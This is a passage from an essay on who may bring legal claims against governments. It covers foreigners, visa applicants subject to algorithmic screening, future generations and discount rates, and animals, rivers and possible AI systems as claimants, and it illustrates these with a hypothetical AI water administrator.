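A State Department spokesman replied that foreigners "do not have the same First Amendment rights as American citizens", as quoted in McGraw Hill's *Unions Sue Trump Administration over Social Media 'Surveillance' Program* (2025). The unions also argue that the programme burdens their members' right to hear what foreign residents have to say, as summarised in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. This claim partly avoids the spokesman's objection, because an American citizen can claim that right whatever rights her foreign colleagues have.

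The government argued that the unions lacked standing, Law360 reported in March 2026. On 1 October Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, according to EFF (2026). The case can go ahead, but the ruling did not settle whether the programme is lawful. This dispute comes closer to being about an AI system's goal than the Dutch regulator's did, because if the programme does aim to punish people for their opinions, making it more accurate would make it worse.

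### Applying to enter

Most people think that a state may decide for itself how many immigrants to admit and on what criteria. Carens observes that those who hold this view still tend to agree that a democracy should not exclude people by race or religion, and should admit the immediate families of people who already live there. The law is broadly similar. Applicants can seldom get a court to order their admission, but they or their supporters can sometimes get it to reject the way a government chooses among them.

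From 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green. Officials gave red applications more scrutiny, and had to justify approving one to a more senior colleague. The tool used nationality as an input, and automatically gave a red rating to applicants whose nationality was on a "suspect" list. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) gives approval rates of about 99.5% for green applications and 48.59% for red ones.

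The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, applied for judicial review of the tool in 2020, with support from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. Few applicants would have sued on their own, because people refused a visit visa can usually appeal only on human rights grounds, and a court case costs far more than the trip.

British equality law bans discrimination by nationality but lets a minister authorise closer scrutiny of some nationalities. JCWI argued that the tool went beyond closer scrutiny, because an official who saw a red rating would tend to look for reasons to refuse. An official inspection had warned in 2017 that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool", according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* by the chief inspector of borders and immigration (Neal, 2023).

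JCWI also argued that the tool was irrational because its past results influenced its later ratings. A refused visa counted as an "adverse event" against the applicant's nationality, and enough adverse events could put a nationality on the suspect list. For example, two countries might have equally honest applicants, but one gets onto the list after an unusual year. Its applicants then get red ratings and officials refuse about half of them, while applicants from the other country get green ratings and officials refuse one in 200. If a country is listed whenever officials refuse more than a tenth of its applicants, only the first country will be on the list from then on. The real approval rates don't prove that this happened, since the red applications may have been weaker to begin with.

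The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory, but in August 2020, before any hearing, it agreed to stop using it and redesign the process. It also promised to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection and to disclose the results, according to JCWI's barristers (Monckton Chambers, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, 2020).

At first the replacement ignored nationality. Staff checked four things, including whether the applicant had been in work for two years and whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of their income. They treated an application as simple if it passed at least three checks. But Neal records that in October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. He judged that the system appeared to comply with equality law, provided the Home Office kept its reviews up to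 date.

The newer rules, set out in the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023), contain more safeguards. Staff need statistical evidence before they single out a group. For example, they might single out first-time travellers from a listed country who work for a particular employer if such applicants have been submitting forged bank statements. Officials must not base their decision on how the system sorted the application.

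JCWI therefore got rid of the tool and perhaps improved what replaced it, but the government was using nationality again within fifteen months. JCWI had challenged the method and never asked a court to decide whether Britain should try to keep out people who might overstay. A right to challenge only "AI" decisions might not have covered either the old system or its replacement, because a minister, Seema Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*, told parliament that neither used AI.

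An American ruling in August 2026 followed a similar pattern, although it did not concern an algorithm. The government had halted immigrant visas for people from 75 countries, saying they would probably rely on public benefits. A judge found that this illegally discriminated by nationality (Copley, 2026, *Trump administration's 75-country visa ban was illegal, judge rules*). That objection does not rule out the aim of excluding people who would depend on benefits. American courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's decision on a single visa, so challenging the general policy was much more promising than appealing individual decisions.

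Asylum seekers have stronger rights than tourists because states have promised by treaty not to return refugees to danger, but asylum seekers may not know what there is to challenge. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search information about applicants' home countries, and doesn't tell the applicants. The report draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. In the Home Office's own trial, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. A lawyer advising the group concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully, and warned that applicants might have no chance to correct mistakes about themselves. According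 to Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), officials also routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information about AI in immigration.

The farmer could use arguments like JCWI's if people downstream had to apply to the AI administrator for water. She could object that the system counted her nationality against her, and might get it suspended while officials redesigned it. As things are, the upstream government can close the sluice without receiving an application from anyone. An upstream charity might sue on her behalf, but it would need an equality law that protects people abroad.

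### People who stay abroad

In 2020, six young people from Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights that emissions from 33 countries were worsening heatwaves and wildfires that threatened their lives and health. The European Convention on Human Rights requires each state to protect the rights of everyone within its jurisdiction. A state's jurisdiction normally stops at its borders, but it can extend to foreign land its army controls or to a prisoner its agents hold abroad.

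The claimants in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) argued that the 32 foreign states had jurisdiction over them because those states controlled the emissions that harmed them. The Court accepted that states control emissions from their own territory and that these emissions harm people elsewhere, but it held unanimously that controlling something that affects a person's interests is not enough to give a state jurisdiction over that person. Otherwise almost anyone in the world could bring a claim against any of these states, and the states could not tell in advance to whom they owed duties. The Court also rejected the claim against Portugal, because the claimants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. It did not decide whether the countries' climate policies were good enough.

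The farmer would probably fail in the same way, because upstream officials control the sluice but not her or her land. She could reply that the Court was worried about an unlimited number of claimants, whereas only 500,000 people depend on this river and they are easy to identify. That seems a good reason to treat her differently, but the Court's test does not depend on how many people a state harms. She could not easily sue in her own country either, since courts generally refuse to judge another state's official acts.

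Other human rights bodies have interpreted jurisdiction more broadly. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2017 that if an activity in one country causes serious environmental harm in another, the victims are within the first country's jurisdiction when it controls the activity. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took a similar approach in a case that children brought over emissions, though it dismissed the case because they had not gone to national courts first. If the upstream country had accepted the authority of such a body, the farmer could get a hearing under this rule and perhaps a finding that the country had violated her rights.

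The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions, gives the public rights to information, participation and access to courts, regardless of citizenship, nationality or domicile. It has more than 40 members, mostly in Europe and Central Asia. In 2017, the committee that monitors the treaty found that Britain had not given people in Germany a reasonable chance to learn about and comment on its planned Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, but the finding did not stop construction.

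If the upstream country were a party to the Aarhus Convention, the farmer could ask for records of water releases, comment on an official plan for operating the sluices, and go to court on the same terms as an upstream farmer. But she could not challenge anything that upstream citizens couldn't. The treaty also exempts bodies acting in a legislative capacity, so it would probably not let her challenge a welfare weight the legislature had written into statute.

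It might help her indirectly. When authorities approve certain projects, such as large dams, they must take due account of public comments. Evidence of foreign losses cannot change the AI administrator's choice when those losses have a weight of zero, so the farmer could argue that an agency that simply adopts that choice has taken no account of her comments. The agency might answer that an official reads the comments before approving the plan. A court would then have to decide whether this official ever changes anything.

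The Espoo Convention of 1991 covers environmental assessments across borders. Before approving a large dam that is likely to cause significant harm abroad, the upstream government would have to notify the government downstream, give people there the same opportunity to comment as its own public, and explain its final decision. It could still build the dam. An AI administrator makes assessment harder to time, because it might adjust the sluices thousands of times a year and no single adjustment would count as a project. To be useful, the assessment would have to happen before the government approved the system and its objective. A later protocol extends assessment to some official plans and programmes, but imposes only a weak duty for legislation.

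### Reasons to limit outsiders' claims

Upstream citizens might say that self-government entitles them to decide what happens to the water in their own country. Carens describes a common view of immigration on which a state need not consider outsiders' interests at all, as long as it respects a few moral limits. Applied to the river, this view would seem to permit giving the farmer's interests zero weight. But refusing a visa usually denies someone a benefit, whereas closing the sluice takes away water that the farmer already uses.

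Some philosophers reject the common view even for immigration. Arash Abizadeh argues that border controls coerce the people they keep out, so those people are entitled to take part in deciding on them. Carens, who thinks a just world would have largely open borders, replies that taking part does not guarantee a fair result. Temporary workers might agree to give up important rights in return for admission, because "desperate people will agree to almost anything". He would rule out some options no matter who decides. For the farmer, a rule forbidding the upstream country to ruin her land would be worth more than a small share in the decision.

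*The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* (Gould, 2024) proposes giving outsiders a right to democratic input when a decision seriously affects their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. This threshold is meant to keep outsiders' claims from overwhelming self-government. Decision-makers would have to hear from the affected outsiders directly rather than imagine their needs. The farmer would probably qualify if she could no longer feed herself, but the hotel owner who lost a view would not. A court could decide the cases in between as they came up.

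Citizens may also want reciprocity. If upstream courts hear the farmer but downstream courts would not hear upstream citizens, the upstream country takes on a risk for nothing in return. A treaty can bind both sides, but a downstream country has little to bargain with over water because it can't cut off a river that flows towards it. In 1997 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on shared rivers that bars countries from discriminating by nationality or residence when people seek a remedy for serious cross-border harm, unless the countries concerned agree otherwise. Only China, Turkey and Burundi voted against it, and all three are upstream on major rivers. Insisting on reciprocity would therefore leave people unprotected where they most need protection, and would make the farmer suffer for her government's choices.

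Another objection is that citizens share burdens that outsiders escape. Upstream taxpayers paid for the dam and the AI administrator, and they will live with the results if a court changes the policy. This is a stronger reason to deny the farmer a vote on the upstream budget than to refuse to hear her complaint. Foreign residents pay the same taxes without a vote, and the farmer has three times as much at stake in the choice of policy as any citizen.

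Compensation would answer much of this objection. Suppose the upstream country had to pay for all the losses it caused downstream, and that money could make up for them. Policy A would bring its citizens 10 million units, but they would owe 3 million in compensation, leaving them with less than the 8 million they would get from Policy B. If each foreigner stood to lose only 3 units, the citizens would owe 1.5 million and keep 8.5 million under Policy A. They could then choose Policy A without leaving the foreigners worse off. With a welfare weight of one but no compensation, Policy A would also win in that case, but the foreigners would bear the loss. A right to compensation could therefore protect them better than full weight in the objective, and it would leave the upstream legislature free to choose its own policy.

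The remaining argument is that the farmer already has a government to speak for her. Governments can bargain over many issues at once, and a lawsuit might upset a deal that would benefit everyone. But a government does not have to take up a citizen's complaint, and it may prefer to trade her water for fishing rights or a loan.

Argentina took up such a complaint in 2006, when it sued Uruguay for authorising two pulp mills on the river between them. It brought the case to the International Court of Justice, which hears only states. In 2010 the court ruled that Uruguay should have notified Argentina and negotiated before authorising the mills, but it found no proof of unlawful pollution and let the one mill that had opened, in 2007, keep operating. It also found that the agreements Argentina relied on did not require Uruguay to consult the people living nearby. Some residents on the Argentine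 side had meanwhile blocked a bridge between the two countries for more than three years.

Diplomacy may still be the best way to settle the welfare weight. The two governments could agree that the AI administrator must give people downstream a weight of at least 0.7, which would be enough for it to choose Policy B. The farmer would then need a right to bring a claim if the upstream country broke the agreement and her own government chose not to raise the breach.

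## Can people who do not yet exist have claims against a government?

The two governments could reach an agreement that suits everyone alive but seriously harms people who will live in the basin later. Policy A, for example, drains groundwater that people will need a century from now, and those people could not take part in the negotiations.

Some philosophers doubt that future residents have any claim against people today, because those residents do not exist yet and may owe their existence to the policy they would complain about.

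### Can someone who does not exist hold a right?

The economist Wilfred Beckerman argued that people who don't exist cannot have anything, whether long hair, a taste for Mozart or rights. If so, the upstream government cannot violate the rights of someone who does not exist yet and will be born in 2110.

The usual reply is that a right only has to exist at the time it is violated. Suppose a man buries a bomb under a school and sets the timer for 100 years. The children it will kill do not exist yet, but they will have a right to life when it goes off, so he has a duty today not to set it. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg made a similar point about interests. We don't know who the people of the next century will be, but we know they will need things like water, and that we can affect whether they have it.

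This reply is convincing, but it leaves courts with a practical difficulty, because most legal procedures need a claimant now.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the other objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit doubted that many people could truly say they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

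Suppose a million people will live in the basin in a century under either policy, but the choice of policy determines which people are born. Under Policy B, each will have 80 units of welfare. Under Policy A, the wells will be dry and each will have 60 units, which still makes their lives worth living. Policy A does not make the people born under it worse off, because under Policy B they would never have existed. The people who would have had 80 units cannot complain either, because under Policy A they are never born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

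Claims by future people are awkward for courts, which usually ask whether a claimant is worse off than she would have been without the government's conduct. US federal courts also ask whether a ruling would help her, but a ruling that saved the groundwater would mean that other people were born instead of the later residents.

Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live under either policy, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life. He therefore did not conclude that draining the groundwater was acceptable. The duty to avoid the worse outcome is owed to no one in particular. An AI administrator that adds up welfare would already follow this reasoning, since it would compare 60 million units of welfare with 80 million. But if its engineers defined a loss as the difference between one person's welfare under each policy, it would find no losses.

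Parfit's principle does not cover policies that change how many people live. Adding up welfare can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, a result Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion".

Another reply is that a government can violate people's rights without making them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Similarly, if everyone has a right to safe drinking water, people living in the basin in a century can complain if they have none. Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a complaint, though some might not. This reply suits courts, which often enforce minimum standards, but it doesn't protect people who have the minimum and would only have been better off with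 more.

A claim might also belong to living members of a community that wants to continue. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* (Pedersen and Sulyok, 2024) describes a 2022 decision by the UN Human Rights Committee about islanders in Australia's Torres Strait. The Committee found that Australia had not adapted adequately to climate change, which threatened the islanders' ability to pass on their culture to later generations. The living islanders held the right, so nobody had to identify their descendants.

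The non-identity problem does not affect today's children at all. A five-year-old in the basin exists whichever policy the government now chooses.

### Discounting a loss a century away

Even an objective that counts later residents can give them very little weight. Economists often discount future gains and losses by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a loss of 100 units a century from now counts as 100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 5.2 units today. If the legislature declared that everyone has a welfare weight of one, this discount rate would in effect reduce the weight of people living a century from now to about 0.052.

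In the original example, Policy A beats Policy B by 10 million to 8 million when the foreigners have zero weight. Suppose draining the groundwater also leaves residents 100 years from now worse off by 30 million units.

| Discount rate | Later loss counts as | Policy A | Policy B | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 million | −20 million | 8 million | B |
| 1% | 11.1 million | −1.1 million | 8 million | B |
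| 3% | 1.6 million | 8.4 million | 8 million | A |
| 5% | 0.2 million | 9.8 million | 8 million | A |

The policies tie at a discount rate of about 2.7%. At any higher rate, the AI administrator would impose a loss of 30 million units on later residents to gain 2 million for citizens today.

Economists commonly build the discount rate from two parts. The first is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight just because it comes later. The second reflects the expectation that later people will be richer, so an extra unit of income will matter less to them. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government used 0.1% for the first and 1.3% for the second, a total of 1.4%. William Nordhaus preferred rates closer to the returns on investments, roughly 4% or more. A loss of 100 units a century from now counts as about 25 at Stern's rate and about 2 at 4%.

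The second part makes sense when later people will be richer. If dry wells will make later residents poorer than people today, the same reasoning supports giving their losses more weight.

Pure time preference is harder to defend. The economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Parfit pointed out that nobody would discount a harm by some percentage for each yard of distance. Stern's 0.1% rate only allowed for the chance that humanity would not survive. Some economists, including Kenneth Arrow, have worried that without time preference, people today would have to make enormous sacrifices for the many generations to come. Parfit thought this was a reason to limit the sacrifices, not to treat later harms as if they mattered less.

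Supporters of discounting also point out that the upstream country could invest 1.6 million units at 3% and have about 30 million in a century to compensate the later residents. Its citizens would still be slightly better off under Policy A. But this works only if someone sets up the fund, every government for a century leaves it alone, and money can replace the water. If an AI administrator discounts the loss without creating the fund, the later residents are not compensated.

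### Whom the courts have admitted

In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), Filipino children sued to end all the country's timber licences. The Philippine Supreme Court let them sue on behalf of both themselves and generations not yet born. *Intergenerational Equity* (Wewerinke-Singh and Mead, 2025) explains that the court thought the children were also performing a duty to later generations by asserting their own right to a sound environment.

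The ruling let the case proceed but did not cancel any licences. The children could also have sued for themselves alone, so the outcome did not depend on accepting the unborn as plaintiffs. In a separate opinion in 2015, Justice Marvic Leonen criticised lawsuits on behalf of future generations because people can appoint themselves as representatives, and a defeat might prevent those generations from raising the same arguments.

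The German case *Neubauer* concerned a 2019 law that required Germany to cut its emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030 but left later cuts largely unspecified. The claimants included children and adults in Germany, 15 people from Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations. The Federal Constitutional Court admitted the individuals' claims but not those of the associations, which wanted to act as "advocates of nature".

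The German Federal Constitutional Court stressed in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) that the claimants were asserting their own rights, not those of unborn people, who do not yet have enforceable rights. The government's expert advisers had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The law allowed it to emit most of that by 2030, so the claimants might face drastic restrictions on their freedom later in their lives. They could bring the claim even though almost everyone in Germany would face the same restrictions. The judges explicitly contrasted this approach with the EU test that the clementine importer had failed.

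The claimants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use this argument, because future German restrictions would not apply to them. They also argued that Germany had a duty to protect them from climate change. The court did not decide whether Germany had such a duty, but found that Germany would have fulfilled it.

The claimants in Germany won in part, and the court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify the later cuts. Parliament acted within months and also raised the 2030 target to 65%.

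*A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations* (Koessler and Araújo, 2021) reads the decision as extending the right to life to future generations. The court said only that the state has an "objective" duty to protect them, meaning one that applies although they hold no corresponding right. This resembles Parfit's duty owed to no one in particular. Living claimants can still use this duty, because the court will not accept a restriction on their freedom that conflicts with the state's environmental duties.

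In *Juliana v. United States*, filed in 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government for promoting fossil fuels, and the climate scientist James Hansen joined them as guardian for future generations. A federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that climate change had injured some of the young people, but ruled two to one that judges could not order the sweeping remedy the plaintiffs wanted. The court never decided whether Hansen could represent people not yet born. The case ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

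In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association of older women complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Swiss climate policy. The court rejected the four women's complaints because they did not meet its especially high threshold for individual victims, but it admitted the association's complaint. It then found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, according to the court's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

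The association that brought the case against Switzerland represented living people. The judges said that states' duties under the European Convention extend only to people now alive, but they also said that sharing burdens fairly between generations was particularly important. The governments that supervise compliance with the court's rulings were not satisfied with Switzerland's response and asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

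In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states should have due regard for the interests of future generations when deciding how to meet their climate obligations. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other legal rules, but did not give future generations a right to bring claims. In January 2026 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island, from climate change. Greenpeace brought that case, again for people already alive.

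### Living children and people not yet born

Courts often treat children and future generations as the same group. In 2018, for example, Colombia's Supreme Court ruled for a group of young people over deforestation in the Amazon. Their lawyers had argued at length that children were a future generation, but the court called them a future generation without explaining why. Nolan, in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts*, distinguishes harm to children now, harm to the same children when they are adults, and harm to people not yet born.

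In *Mathur*, young claimants challenged Ontario's climate target. In 2020, an Ontario court treated future generations as people who do not yet exist, and asked separately whether the claimants could represent them. It allowed them to do so under Canada's rules on public-interest standing, partly because the claimants had a real stake in the issue and a useful perspective on it.

Lawyers have good reasons to choose children as claimants. Children attract publicity and help people picture an otherwise abstract group. Suing for living children also avoids a concern, reported by Nolan, that enforceable rights for unborn people might be used to restrict abortion. However, one climate complaint in South Korea included a foetus among its claimants.

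The difference between a living child's claim and a future person's claim matters most when a court chooses a remedy. Suppose a basin's groundwater does not refill and will last 40 years at the current rate of pumping. A ten-year-old sues because it will run out when she is 50. The court orders the AI administrator to halve the pumping, so the water lasts 80 years, until she is 90. This meets her needs, but someone born in the basin a century from now will have no groundwater.

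Their interests can also conflict. Stopping the pumping would save water for the later residents, but it might put the girl's parents out of work. Nolan points out that money spent protecting the distant future may not be available to reduce child poverty now. A court cannot weigh these interests properly if it treats the girl as a representative of everyone who will ever live there. Judges might also stretch children's rights to cover problems that have little to do with children, which could weaken protection for both children and future generations.

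Defining future generations clearly would not remove every difficulty. The human rights scholar John Knox suggests defining a future generation as everyone who will be alive in a particular year, such as 2100. Many of those people are already alive, so this definition avoids a sharp line at birth but puts the girl and the later residents back in one group. No definition would help a court determine what people will need in 100 years. Pedersen and Sulyok suggest that judges may have become more receptive to these lawsuits partly because scientists now expect severe effects within 15 to 20 years, when most of today's children will still be alive.

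### Does a government answer only to its present members?

A democratic government answers to people who can vote it out. If a judge blocks a policy to protect people in the next century, today's citizens lose its benefits, and nobody from the next century can confirm that the loss was worthwhile. A proxy could speak for those future people, and some countries have appointed future generations commissioners to do so, but the people represented can never dismiss their proxy.

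The German judges drew the opposite conclusion from part of this objection. They argued that the constitution limits what a majority may do to the environment because elections encourage politicians to think short-term and future generations have no voice in current politics. Democratic legislators had themselves written that limit into the constitution. The European Court of Human Rights similarly said that the people whom climate change will affect most are at a "distinct representational disadvantage".

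Voters care about their children and grandchildren, which gives the near future some informal representation. Nolan expects this representation to work differently for living children and people not yet born. A parent in the basin may vote to keep the wells full for her daughter, but she has less reason to think about strangers a century away.

Governments also treat the state as outlasting its present members. They borrow money for decades and expect later taxpayers to repay it. If those taxpayers count as members of the country for the purpose of repaying its debt, it would be odd not to count them when the government drains the groundwater. Stilz's account of self-government, which values the continuity of a people, seems to support including them too.

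Judges or proxies may still impose their own preferences in the name of people who cannot contradict them. One way to limit this risk is to protect later people's choices without guessing what they will choose. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, whose work Wewerinke-Singh and Mead summarise, argued that each generation should leave the next enough resources to pursue its own values. Later residents could not, for example, refill depleted groundwater, although they could repeal a bad water law.

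A court can also insist that elected representatives make such decisions openly. In *Neubauer*, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament itself had to set the total emissions allowed in each period, and could not just approve the government's figures. A court could similarly require the legislature to publicly debate and set an AI administrator's discount rate and limit on pumping, instead of leaving them to the system or its engineers. Today's citizens would still make these decisions through their representatives.

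## Can animals, rivers or AI systems be claimants?

The basin's fish and river will never be able to speak for themselves. But people have gone to court on behalf of whales, elephants and a forest, and have sometimes won.

### Suing about an animal, or as one

In a 1972 article, *Should Trees Have Standing?*, the American law professor Christopher Stone explained what it would mean for a natural object to hold a legal right. Some public body has to be willing to review what people do to the object. Stone then added three conditions:

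- someone can start a legal action at the object's behest
- the court takes injury to the object itself into account when it decides whether to grant relief
- the relief benefits the object

A lawsuit over harm to an animal can depend on someone else's decision to sue, ignore the animal's injury and provide it no remedy. Suppose Policy A would kill the fish in a river and cost a downstream fishing club 200,000 units, and the club has standing. The club may decide that suing is too much trouble. If it does sue, the court will weigh the club's loss, not the deaths of the fish, against the 2 million units that upstream citizens gain under Policy A rather than Policy B. The club might then drop the case in exchange for 300,000 units, which would more than cover its loss, and the fish would still die.

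Stone compared two societies that both allow slavery. In one, a master can sue someone who beats his slave and recover the slave's lost market value. In the other, the slave can sue for his own pain and keep the money. Only the second society gives the slave a right against the person who beat him, although he is still a slave.

Stone hoped to influence a US Supreme Court case in which the Sierra Club, a conservation group, was trying to stop Disney from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California. The Court ruled 4–3 that the club lacked standing because it had not said that its members used the valley. Justice William Douglas cited Stone in his dissent and wrote that the valley itself should have been the claimant. The club amended its complaint to mention its members' visits, and the case continued. American conservation groups still usually sue this way, which is why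 standing in the *Lujan* case depended on two people's travel plans rather than on harm to crocodiles.

### Whales and a macaque

A lawyer in Hawaii tried the other approach, suing President George W. Bush in the name of the "Cetacean Community", meaning all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The US Navy had developed a sonar that sends loud pulses hundreds of miles through the sea, and the lawyer said it injured the animals and disrupted their feeding and mating. He wanted the government to review the sonar's environmental effects before using it in wartime or under a perceived heightened threat.

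In *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, Judge Fletcher (2004), writing for the appeals court, found nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from letting animals sue. Companies, ships and infants can already be claimants, though none can instruct a lawyer unaided. But he held that none of the four statutes the cetaceans' lawyer relied on let animals sue. The Endangered Species Act, for example, lets any "person" sue, and its definition of a person lists individuals, companies and public bodies. Animals appear in the Act as the things it protects. If lawmakers had wanted animals to sue, the court wrote, "they could, and should, have said so plainly", a line Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2025) quote in their database of legal cases about nature.

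The whales' lawyer had some support in a 1988 opinion from the same court, which said that the palila, an endangered Hawaiian bird, "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". Fletcher called this a rhetorical flourish. Conservation groups had sued alongside the bird, and since they had standing, the court had not needed to decide whether the bird did.

A suit brought by humans protected the whales more than the one brought in their own name. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the Navy's routine peacetime use of the same sonar and won a permanent order restricting that use in waters rich in marine life.

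In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia took photographs of itself with the British photographer David Slater's camera. The campaign group PETA later sued Slater on the monkey's behalf for copyright infringement. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit followed its earlier decision in a case about whales. It reluctantly accepted that the Constitution did not bar the monkey's claim, but held that the Copyright Act does not let animals sue.

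By then PETA had settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities that protect macaques. PETA asked the court to drop the appeal, but the judges refused and complained that PETA seemed to be putting its own interests ahead of Naruto's. It is hard to say what those interests were, although a macaque has no use for a copyright and may well benefit from having its forest protected.

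### Elephants and a woolly monkey

Lawyers for captive animals have a clearer idea of what their clients need. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group, wanted to move an elephant named Happy to a sanctuary from the Bronx Zoo, where she had lived since 1977. It asked New York's courts for habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner.

New York's highest court refused in 2022, by five votes to two, to grant habeas corpus to an elephant. The majority said that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and that legal rights belong to those who can bear legal duties, which elephants cannot. It also worried that the same argument might apply to pets, farm animals and laboratory animals, and said the legislature could give elephants more protection if they needed it. Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that courts had used habeas corpus to free slaves when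 the law treated them as property. On this view, a judge can ask whether the captivity is justified without first settling whether the prisoner is a legal person.

Colorado's Supreme Court took the narrower approach in January 2025, when it unanimously rejected a claim on behalf of five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The state's habeas corpus statute protects a "person", and the court held that an elephant is not one, however intelligent or social. Scientists had given evidence about elephants' minds, but it could not affect the result, just as the farmer's records could not affect a policy that gave her zero weight.

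Ecuador's Constitutional Court reasoned differently because the country's constitution has said since 2008 that nature has rights, including the right to respect for its existence. Estrellita, a woolly monkey, had lived in a librarian's home for 18 years, since she was an infant. Officials seized her in 2019 because keeping wild animals is illegal, and put her in a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian, unaware that Estrellita had died, applied for habeas corpus to get her back.

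The court ruled in 2022 that nature's rights protect individual wild animals as well as species and ecosystems. It found that people had violated Estrellita's rights twice, first by taking her from the forest and then by moving her to the zoo without considering what she needed after so long among humans. It added that an animal's rights depend on its species and on how species live together, so a monkey's right to life does not forbid a jaguar from eating it. The court also did not forbid people from eating animals.

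Estrellita came closer than Happy to holding a right under Stone's conditions, because the judges treated the harm to her as the wrong at issue. But she was dead, so no relief could benefit her. The court instead ordered officials to write rules for the treatment of seized animals and ordered the legislature to pass a law on animal rights.

### A forest and a lagoon

The same constitution lets anyone ask the authorities to enforce nature's rights. When the government allowed a state mining company to explore Los Cedros, a cloud forest in the country's north-west, a local council went to court. Nobody had to show that they had planned to visit the forest. In 2021 the Constitutional Court cancelled the permits and banned mining there. The judges considered the harm to the forest and its species, including a critically endangered spider monkey, and decided that where extinction is a risk, the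 state must act before scientists are certain.

In 2022 Spain's parliament granted legal personhood to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in the south-east, and its drainage basin, with rights to exist, to protection and to restoration. Fertiliser from farms had polluted the lagoon, fish had died there in huge numbers, and more than 600,000 people had signed a proposal to protect it. Anyone can sue in the lagoon's name, and a claimant who wins recovers the legal costs. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024 by seven votes to five.

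In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) divide legal persons into two kinds. The law creates "fictional" persons, such as companies, because they are useful, and can abolish them when they are not. It recognises "non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, because of what they already are, and may not abolish their basic rights. They regard a river with rights as a fictional person. Strictly, the legal person is an arrangement of humans with powers and duties concerning the river, and no one has to believe that the river minds what happens to it in order to grant it rights.

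They also write that the law everywhere treats animals as objects, which is hard to reconcile with the Estrellita ruling. But their distinction helps explain why legislatures have found it easier to give rights to lagoons than to elephants. Parliament could give the Mar Menor rights without implying anything about other lagoons, but if an elephant has rights because of the kind of mind it has, every animal with a similar mind has the same claim.

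A right for the river in the basin could change the AI administrator's choice even if the river had no welfare weight. If the river had a right to a minimum summer flow and Policy A breached it, the system would have to reject Policy A even if that policy scored higher. But the right would need to be fairly precise. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A federal judge struck the measure down a year later because it was too vague about what it prohibited.

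### Sebo's argument from uncertainty

The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2025) argues in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* that the law should treat many insects, and some future AI systems, as legal persons with at least minimal rights and standing. This goes much further than any court has. His argument is based on how people already deal with risk and does not depend on showing that a bee can suffer.

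Sebo argues that many insects have at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering morally. Bees learn by watching one another, and some insects respond to painkillers as humans do. A one in a thousand chance is large enough to deserve some consideration, which is why driving drunk is wrong even if the chance of killing somebody is that small. Sebo thinks similar reasoning will apply to AI systems that can perceive, remember, plan and solve problems.

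To get from morality to law, he considers four theories of what makes something a legal person: being human, being party to a social contract, belonging to a community, or having certain mental capacities. Each of the last three has a demanding and an undemanding version. The demanding versions require abilities, such as rational agreement, that babies and some adults lack, yet everyone accepts that babies are legal persons. The undemanding versions include babies but may also include other creatures.

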